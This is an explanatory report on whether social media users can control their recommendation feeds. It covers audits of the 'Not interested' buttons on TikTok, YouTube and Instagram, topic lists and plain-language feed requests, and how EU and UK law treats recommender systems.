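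In Mozilla's survey of 2,758 people, 39.3% felt that YouTube's controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls deliberately don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. A user who taps "not interested" on a political video may expect the whole topic to go away, which YouTube never intended.

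### Does TikTok respond to a tap or to what people watch?

On TikTok, tapping a button can affect the feed more than watching videos does. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this with copies of the same account. They used each original account to search for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos on the For You page, TikTok's main feed, watching those on the account's topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each came to make up 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. On accounts that had shown no interest in anything, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other two.

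The researchers then recorded the messages that the app had sent to TikTok about what the account watched, and replayed them from new accounts. TikTok's software treated the copies as if they had the same history, so any later difference between them came from what each copy did next. In a first test on cooking, the results over the next 200 videos were:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
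|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Using the button reduced cooking videos by 84% compared with continuing to watch them, to a level not significantly different from that in an account with no history.

Kaplan and colleagues compared skipping videos with tapping "Not interested" 15 times, five for each topic. The accounts using the button watched each video on the topic before tapping it, so TikTok received a stated preference that contradicted their behaviour. Tapping still reduced how often the topic appeared significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

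The result is striking because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching shaped the For You page more than any other action tested. The audit also found that TikTok may ignore deliberate actions by some test accounts, and that small changes in how an account behaves can alter the results. The audit's findings differed considerably from those of studies three years earlier, so the 84% may not hold for long.

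The effect was also reversible. After 200 videos, some accounts that had been skipping or rejecting their topic went back to watching it. Kaplan and colleagues called it a "relapse" if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a copy that kept skipping or rejecting them. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. Relapses were least common for sports betting. The test could miss moderate changes, since a rise from 5% to 11% of the feed would not have counted.

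Whether it is a fault for TikTok to resume showing a topic after a user has asked not to see it depends on the user. Someone who got tired of cooking videos and then became interested again would want TikTok to show them. A person trying to give up gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment but would still want the earlier request to stand. The two cases look the same in the data, so a platform that wanted to treat them differently would have to ask the user.

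Kaplan and colleagues warn that real people will get different results. The test accounts had a single topic of interest, never switched to another and rejected that topic at every opportunity. Real users also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

### What is left after a successful tap

In the cooking test, the button reduced cooking videos to about the level that TikTok shows an account with no history, but not below it. This limit matters for people who object to sensitive content, because many of them have never sought it out. If a platform shows every new user a few violent videos to see how they react, a person who dislikes violence has not developed an interest that the button could remove.

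This could explain a much less favourable result on Instagram. In 2025, the advocacy group Fairplay and its partners tested Instagram's accounts for teenagers by posing as teenagers. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), tapping "not interested" did not significantly change the type of content Instagram recommended. Their test accounts continued to receive sexual, violent and self-harm material, even on the strictest sensitive-content setting. Fairplay thought Instagram was trying out a broad range of potentially harmful content on the accounts to gauge interest.

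Fairplay's summary gives no figure for the button, so it's hard to compare with the 84% on TikTok. A Meta spokesperson told the BBC that the research misrepresented how the safety tools work and that teenagers now see less harmful content (*Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*).

Of these audits, only Fairplay's looked directly at sexual and violent material. Among the others, the alt-right channels in the YouTube study come closest to sensitive content, and clicking "Not interested" reduced that topic from 18% of homepage recommendations to none. No audit has tested whether the button reduces swearing or insults, which can appear in a video on any subject. A platform that responds by showing fewer videos on the same topic could easily remove polite political videos along with rude ones.

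Applying the audits' figures to the earlier arithmetic gives an estimate of the effect on a whole platform. If 3% of users tapped the button persistently enough to remove 88% of their sensitive content, prevalence would fall by 2.6%. If those users got only the 11% reduction that Mozilla measured, it would fall by 0.3%. If a more prominent button had the same 11% effect but ten times as many people used it, prevalence would fall by 3.3%. Making a weak button easy to find could therefore reduce a platform's total more than making a hidden one powerful, although the button's strength matters far more to a person who is upset by what they see.

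### Topic lists and written requests

Since late 2025, several platforms have let people edit a list of their interests or describe what they want in their own words. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature shows people the topics that the software associates with them in Reels. They can add or remove topics, or tap one to see examples of the videos it covers, according to Social Media Today. Meta tested the feature with a small group before opening it to all American users.

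Facebook has a feature with the same name, which also starts from a list of interests inferred from the person's activity in the app. In October 2026 Facebook added a chatbot that takes requests in plain language, as Hutchinson reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). The requests apply to the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says recommendations respond immediately. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" (formerly "Show more" and "Show less").

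Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced a tool called "Dear Algo" in February 2026 and a second tool based on it, "Your Algo", in June, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. TikTok asks new users to pick topics that interest them and lets people block keywords or refresh their For You page.

None of these platforms has fully explained how it weighs users' requests against their behaviour. Meta has explained part of this for Facebook, where adding an interest gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). The older buttons also change a post's score only temporarily.

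A temporary boost gives a topic a trial period in the feed. In the first section's example, an engagement ranking gave a political quarrel a score of 1.00 and a bicycle repair guide 0.60. Suppose the user asks for more about bicycles and the platform doubles the guide's score for two weeks. The guide now scores 1.20 and comes first. When the boost ends, similar guides return to 0.60 unless the user clicked and commented enough during the boost to raise their predicted engagement.

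This arrangement suits someone with a new hobby that the platform hasn't noticed, but it is less suitable for someone whose wishes and habits conflict, such as the film-lover who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* and left it unwatched for months. A person who asks for documentaries but keeps watching quarrels would get two weeks of documentaries and then the old feed. If a request to see less of something also expired, the unwanted posts could return just because the person had looked at a few of them. Meta's explanation of the extra weight covers interests that people add, but for sensitive content, how long a removal lasts matters more.

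Ammon News points out that customisable feeds also help companies increase engagement, because people get more of what they are likely to watch. A request for more bicycle videos serves both the user and the company, but a request for fewer insults may work against the company's interests if insults keep the user on the platform.

### No public test on sensitive content

No public study appears to have measured whether these topic lists and written requests reduce nudity, hostility or other sensitive content. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) reports that Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, found nine common types of controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. Moy wrote that there was "little understanding" of how platforms label content and how the tools alter people's feeds.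 Instagram's engineers have tested how often suppressed interests come back on the same day, but the test covered interests in general.

A topic list may work less well than a written request because sensitive content is often a matter of manner more than subject. A list of interests might include "politics" or "comedy", but removing "politics" would also remove sober reporting, and a person who likes comedy without swearing has nothing on the list to remove. A written request can state such a preference directly, as in "more politics, but no name-calling". The platform then needs software that recognises name-calling, and that software may not label posts as the user would.

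Platforms could measure the effect of these requests fairly easily. When people ask to see less violence, a company could act at once for a random half of them and wait a week for the rest. The difference in how many violent posts the two groups view during that week would show what the request achieved. Comparing people who ask with people who don't could mislead, because the two groups probably differ, and those who ask may have just seen an unusually bad run of posts that would have ended anyway.

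### What can people put into words?

A clear advantage of written requests over buttons is that people can ask to avoid a subject before it appears. Liu and colleagues point out that people can reject a video only after YouTube has recommended it, by which time it may already have upset them.

But people have to write the request first. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that users' needs are too varied for a fixed menu and that an AI assistant could help, but they doubted many people would write full sentences when so few use a simple button. The small trial of Compass on YouTube supports this doubt. People who had to remember to state their preferences saw far fewer of the videos they wanted than people the software prompted, though Compass also inserted some of those videos itself.

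People also leave things out when they describe what they want. In the Bluesky study by Popowski and colleagues, participants rejected fewer posts after an AI interviewer followed up on their written descriptions. The interviewer evidently drew out preferences they had not thought to mention. Preferences about sensitive content probably depend on many such details, since the same person may enjoy a rude joke about a politician and hate one about their own religion.

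People may find it easier to react to an example than to describe their tastes. Facebook's follow-up questions give them an example by starting from a post they have just liked or disliked. The questions could also clarify why someone tapped "not interested", which is often unclear. Someone who taps it on a video of a street fight might object to the violence, to the person who posted it, or to having seen the same clip three times that day, and each reason calls for a different change to the feed.

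People find it hard to tell whether a request has worked. Mozilla's survey respondents described trial and error, and one said of unwanted videos that "eventually it always comes back". Smith, Bullen and Huerta (2021), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that the messages YouTube showed after a tap were often vague. Some people avoided the controls because they didn't know what would happen or thought they couldn't undo it. Instagram partly solves this problem by showing example videos, so a person can check what kind of videos a topic covers before adding it. The examples don't show how many such videos will appear or for how long.

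## What can user-controlled ranking be expected to do?

A control that works perfectly can give people the feed they want and spare them posts they object to. It does much less to protect other people, or society, from what a user has chosen to see. Public debate often treats these three aims as one, perhaps because they coincide when the content is spam, but they diverge when a user wants to see the content.

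Suppose Daniel dislikes his city's mayor and types "more posts tearing into the mayor" into his app's settings. He knows what he is asking for and enjoys the posts he gets. They are lawful, but partisan and hostile enough for the platform to class them as sensitive.

### One request and three aims

Daniel's request is very good evidence of what he wants, because it matches what he clicks on and because people have more reason to hide a taste for insults than to invent one. Granting the request needn't bother anyone who objects, as long as the platform uses his neighbours' own answers to decide what they see.

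However, Daniel's request reflects only what he gets from the posts. Nobody has consulted the mayor or the residents who would have to live with angrier local politics.

The table shows 100 invented users who each initially see ten posts a week attacking the mayor. Thirty of them, including Daniel, want these posts. The platform then perfectly separates those who want the posts from those who don't, so the 30 see 30 each a week and the other 70 see none.

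| Aim | Measure | Before | After sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people the feed they want | Share of attack views that the viewer wanted | 30% | 100% |
| Spare people who object | Unwanted views | 700 | 0 |
| Reduce harm to others, if every view does equal harm | Total views | 1,000 | 900 |
| Reduce harm to others, if heavy exposure does the most harm | Sum of each user's views squared | 10,000 | 27,000 |

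If every view makes local politics slightly nastier, sorting reduces the harm by 10%. But if the main danger is that heavy exposure leads a few people to threaten the mayor, sorting could nearly triple the harm. Surveying viewers could not show which case is true, because everyone who still sees the attacks is happy with them.

In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) report a similar criticism from experts, who call user controls individualistic and doubt that they address concerns about society. Several members of the team work on Instagram's policies. The paper mentions experiments that instead encourage users to check facts and vote down false posts, which changes the ranking for other people too. A platform could also ask users what ought to spread, as in the survey where Americans opposed the spread of divisive posts.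 But the answers would affect everybody's feed, and the majority could overrule Daniel.

### The case for granting the request

The simplest argument for showing Daniel the posts he asks for is that, as Arcamona and colleagues put it, users know best what they want to see. Nobody would stop him from buying a newspaper that attacked the mayor every morning, and a free press exists partly to criticise people in office. People may also want hostile posts for reasons other than enjoyment. In Ofcom's discussions, people often wanted to know what others were saying about their own group, so one of the mayor's supporters might ask for the same posts as Daniel.

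Demotion interferes with this choice in a way that users can easily miss. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, argues that reducing a post's reach is a form of content moderation, although companies usually assign moderation and recommendation to different teams. Daniel may notice if a platform deletes a post he follows closely, but if it moves such posts down his feed, he sees fewer of them and has no easy way to find out why.

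The most serious objection is that the platform may have created the preference it is now following. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that engagement-driven businesses predictably produce manipulative and addictive designs, which can undermine users' autonomy. If the feed showed attacks to Daniel for a year because he clicked on them, his request may reflect a habit that the feed created.

The evidence is mixed on whether ranking changes what users want. In Kalra's Indian experiment, people who had rarely seen toxic posts did not share more of them after a month of seeing more. On X, users may keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so a ranking could change what people later choose deliberately. Friends and newspapers also shaped Daniel's politics, and his vote still counts. A platform that doubted his request could ask him again after a month without the posts. If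 it refused, it would put its own judgment in place of his, although it is the company that supposedly manipulated him.

The objection is more convincing about features that hold people's attention than about the posts themselves. Daniel may want to see posts attacking the mayor without wanting autoplay to keep him watching until two in the morning. The think tank ITIF (2026) replies that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, books and television might count as addictive too. This is a fair criticism of a vague definition, but unlike a novel, a feed can test what keeps each person watching.

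### Choice as a way to pass on responsibility

A control can also benefit the company by letting it blame people who see unwanted posts for not using the setting, even though few users touch ranking controls. Daniel's neighbour Ruth hates the attacks but will keep seeing them until she opens the settings page, which she has never done.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November. Article 17 of the proposal recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

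Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), expects a repeat of what happened with cookie banners. Companies made refusing cookies so tedious that people became frustrated, and opponents then used that frustration to argue against the privacy rules. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until a user chose them. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed EU action or did not respond.

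Other campaigners are more positive about the proposal. Agustin Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation said it would give people back control of the time and money they spend online (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Protecting people by default also means deciding for them, sometimes wrongly. For example, most adults in Ofcom's trial rejected the reduced feed even when Ofcom had pre-selected it.

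An off switch helps people who use it, so the dispute is mainly about people who don't. A company could settle part of it by measuring unwanted exposure among everyone who objects to the content, including those who have never opened the settings.

### Limits that apply whatever users want

Some rules override both clicks and requests. Arcamona and colleagues say that Instagram makes some content, such as sensationalist or misleading posts, ineligible for recommendation however much engagement it attracts. If a rule like this covered attacks on the mayor, Daniel could still follow accounts that posted them, but the app would not recommend new ones to him.

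Rules of this kind can protect people who do not use the feed. If one of Daniel's favourite posts gives the mayor's home address, Daniel's consent is irrelevant because the mayor is the person at risk.

The case against such limits is strongest for political speech. A rule against attacks on a mayor would protect the mayor from fair criticism as well as abuse. Politicians who write the law, and companies that want their goodwill, have a reason to make the limits too broad. Insults are also hard for software to distinguish from accusations. The ten-day experiment that re-ranked hostile posts on X found only a modest effect on how people felt about the other party.

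Even so, that experiment measured feelings, and a change too small to notice in most people might still matter if it led a few of them to send threats. The best response to the objection is to keep the limits narrow. Banning threats and home addresses requires far less political judgment than banning contempt, and Daniel can still search for what he wants if only recommendations are limited.

Lawmakers are more willing to override children's wishes than adults'. In November 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Under such a ban, a 16-year-old could not opt in to an engagement-ranked feed.

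### What if users don't object?

Platforms often want to demote posts like Daniel's without making a political judgment. Cunningham explains that controversial content brings criticism from the media, advertisers, app stores, politicians, regulators, employees and investors. But a platform also invites criticism if it declares a political post harmful. Demoting the post on the grounds that users dislike it avoids both kinds of criticism.

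A platform can't justify demoting a post by citing users' preferences if users like the post. If thousands of people say they want attacks on the mayor, then by the same reasoning the platform should show them more. A company that follows its surveys only when the answers are negative has some other reason for the demotion and should say what it is.

The other reason may be a good one. A newspaper editor doesn't need readers' permission to reject a vicious letter. But the right rule depends on the reason for it. If advertisers dislike appearing next to insults, the platform could keep advertisements away from those posts without changing Daniel's feed. If the posts put the mayor in danger, it might have to demote them for everyone. If the platform cited user preference in both cases, outsiders couldn't judge whether the rule fits the problem.

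Averages can mislead in a similar way. A platform might conclude that its users dislike divisive posts because 70% of them do, even though Daniel does not. It would then have a reason to demote the posts in the feeds of that 70%, but not in his.

### What the law requires

None of the main EU and UK rules requires a platform to rank posts by what users say they want. Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language the "main parameters" of its recommender systems and any options for changing them (wording from DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*). If a platform offers several ways to order posts, it must let users switch between them easily, but Article 27 does not require it to offer more than one.

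Article 38 goes further for very large platforms and search engines, which must provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Profiling broadly means using personal data to infer things such as a person's interests. This option might not help Ruth, because a feed without profiling could show her whatever was popular in her city, including attacks on the mayor.

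Both articles are in force, but campaigners doubt that companies fully comply. In a March 2026 complaint, EDRi (2026) alleged that YouTube had made its non-profiling option counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

The Digital Services Act handles harm to society separately from user choice. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", taking into account the design of their recommender systems (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A platform could not meet these duties just by showing that a user had asked for the posts it recommended.

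Children's requests have stronger backing than adults' requests. Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). According to *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), the guidelines recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback tools with swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission refers to them when it assesses compliance with Article 28.

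The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest services to give adults tools, such as filters, warnings and blocking, for managing their exposure to certain kinds of content. The law firm Slaughter and May lists the covered content as material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, as well as hateful and abusive content. The list doesn't clearly cover nudity, swearing or ordinary partisan attacks, so the duty applies to only part of what platforms call sensitive. SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the same services also have duties to protect journalism and content of democratic importance. A platform might therefore have to help Ruth hide abuse of the mayor while taking care not to suppress Daniel's criticism.

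The details of these British duties are not yet fully settled. The duties apply to "Category 1" services, which Ofcom says have at least 7 million or 34 million active UK users, depending on their features. Ofcom published its register of these services on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, 2026). Its consultation on a draft code, *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), closed on 2 October. In its November 2025 timetable, Ofcom (2025) planned to publish final versions by mid-2027.

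The Digital Fairness Act is at an earlier stage. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026. When the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) described it the next day, neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position. Under the draft, the law would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so it could not bind companies before December 2027.

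The proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating Daniel into scrolling, even if he never bought anything. But the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is consumer law. One of its stated aims is to reduce harm to consumers, and the mayor is not the consumer here. Article 17 would let Daniel switch off autoplay but would not give him or Ruth a say over how many attacks they see.

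A separate proposal for children, the EU KIDS Act, would bar under-13s from having social media accounts and set a minimum age of 15 for opening one. Those aged 13 or 14 could have limited accounts run through a parent's account. The Commission presented the proposal on 17 September, and it needs the support of Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The two proposals are the first to put the term "addictive design" into the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

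### Requests that bind for a stated time

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, wants feedback from adults to have a lasting effect too. Under this proposal, a request to pause or remove a topic would hold for a stated period unless the user deliberately changed it, so reading one related article would not cancel it. The system could still adjust a softer "show less" request based on the user's behaviour. Followed accounts and search would be unaffected, so a person could pause recommended disaster videos and still read the local newspaper's coverage of a flood.

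A binding request would suit people whose wishes and habits conflict, such as someone trying to give up gambling. On TikTok, rejected topics sometimes came back when the test accounts watched them again, and such a request would prevent that. Daniel doesn't need one, because his clicks would keep the attacks in his feed even after his request expired.

Trattner reports no trial of binding requests but suggests what to test, such as whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether people understand what has replaced it. Binding requests are likely to be limited by how well the software recognises the topic. Suppose Ruth blocks attacks on the mayor for a month, and 20 of every 100 posts would otherwise have been attacks. If the software catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of other posts, it removes 18 attacks and four harmless posts. Two attacks remain among 78 posts, so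 attacks fall from 20% of her feed to 2.6%. That is a large improvement, but a platform that had promised complete removal would have broken its promise. TikTok avoids this problem by saying that its topic controls do not eliminate subjects entirely.

### Categories and protective defaults

Choice by category would let Daniel keep political attacks and Ruth hide them, without either having to accept everything the platform calls sensitive. The best evidence for it is Ofcom's trial of finer settings. Most adults in the trial used them, but it did not establish how much this would reduce the sensitive content they see. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends offering choices about single posts as well as broader ones, such as muting all weight-loss content, at sign-up or after a major update.

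Some tools for Bluesky go further and let people build or share entire feeds. Daniel could follow a feed that another critic of the mayor maintains. One of these tools, Graze Social, lets people who run feeds sell sponsored posts in them. Followers who dislike the resulting feed can drop it without leaving Bluesky, so its owner has a reason to keep them satisfied. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites these tools as examples of user control but gives no figures on how they change what people see.

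Protective defaults have better evidence behind them, because Ofcom's trials show that a default can change the settings of many people who don't feel strongly. A default that hid attacks on the mayor would help Ruth without any effort from her, and Daniel could undo it with one click.

A default could also reduce harm to the mayor, depending on how many attacks the platform shows people who switch it off. In the example with 100 users, suppose all 30 people who want the attacks do so. If they go back to seeing ten attacks each, total views fall from 1,000 to 300. If the platform treats their choice as a request for more and shows them 30 each, total views are 900, as in the table. A platform could therefore let people keep seeing lawful posts without promising to find them as many as possible. Daniel, who asked for more, would not get everything he wanted, but he could still follow accounts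 and search.

### Approval from both sides

Another approach adds a measure of how other people value a post. Feeds that use "bridging" favour posts that appeal across a social or political divide. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes Sparkable, a small platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed about other topics. In 2023, the video site Dailymotion announced a different version, which adds videos that express a strong or different opinion on subjects a person enjoys.

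A platform can build such a signal by taking the lower of the two sides' approval rates. Suppose 90% of a mayor's critics and 10% of the mayor's supporters approve of a post attacking the mayor, while 60% of each side approve of a report on road repairs. If 70% of users are critics, the attack ranks higher by average approval, with 66% against 60%. The report ranks higher by the lower of the two rates, with 60% against 10%.

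A platform could add this signal to its prediction of what each user wants, instead of replacing that prediction. Each post's total in the table is the predicted chance that the user wants it plus half its cross-partisan score. Sam, another neighbour, only slightly prefers the attack.

| User and post | Chance the user wants it | Cross-partisan score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, attack | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
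| Daniel, road report | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Sam, attack | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Sam, road report | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Daniel still sees the attack first, but Sam now sees the road report first. Daniel's order would change only if the weight on the cross-partisan score rose above 0.9. A moderate weight therefore reduces the casual audience for attacks while still showing them to people who strongly want them, much as the tie-break in Milli and colleagues' simulation did.

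The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives no trial results for Sparkable or Dailymotion. In the closest live test, Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization from such a ranking alone. However, their test used a language model's guesses, and real users' ratings might work better.

Signals of "quality" vary even more, because someone has to decide what quality means. Some feeds penalise toxic language, while the news service Sill ranks links by how many people in a user's network have shared them. Sill's rule is easy to explain, but sharing is a form of engagement, so in a network of the mayor's critics the rule could put attacks on the mayor at the top.

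Cross-partisan approval has a different weakness. Suppose a reporter proves that the mayor took bribes, and the mayor's supporters refuse to believe it. The story would get a low score, as an insult would, even though it may be the most important political post of the year. A platform could reduce this risk by giving the score little weight and exempting well-sourced reporting, but it would then have to decide which reporting was well sourced.
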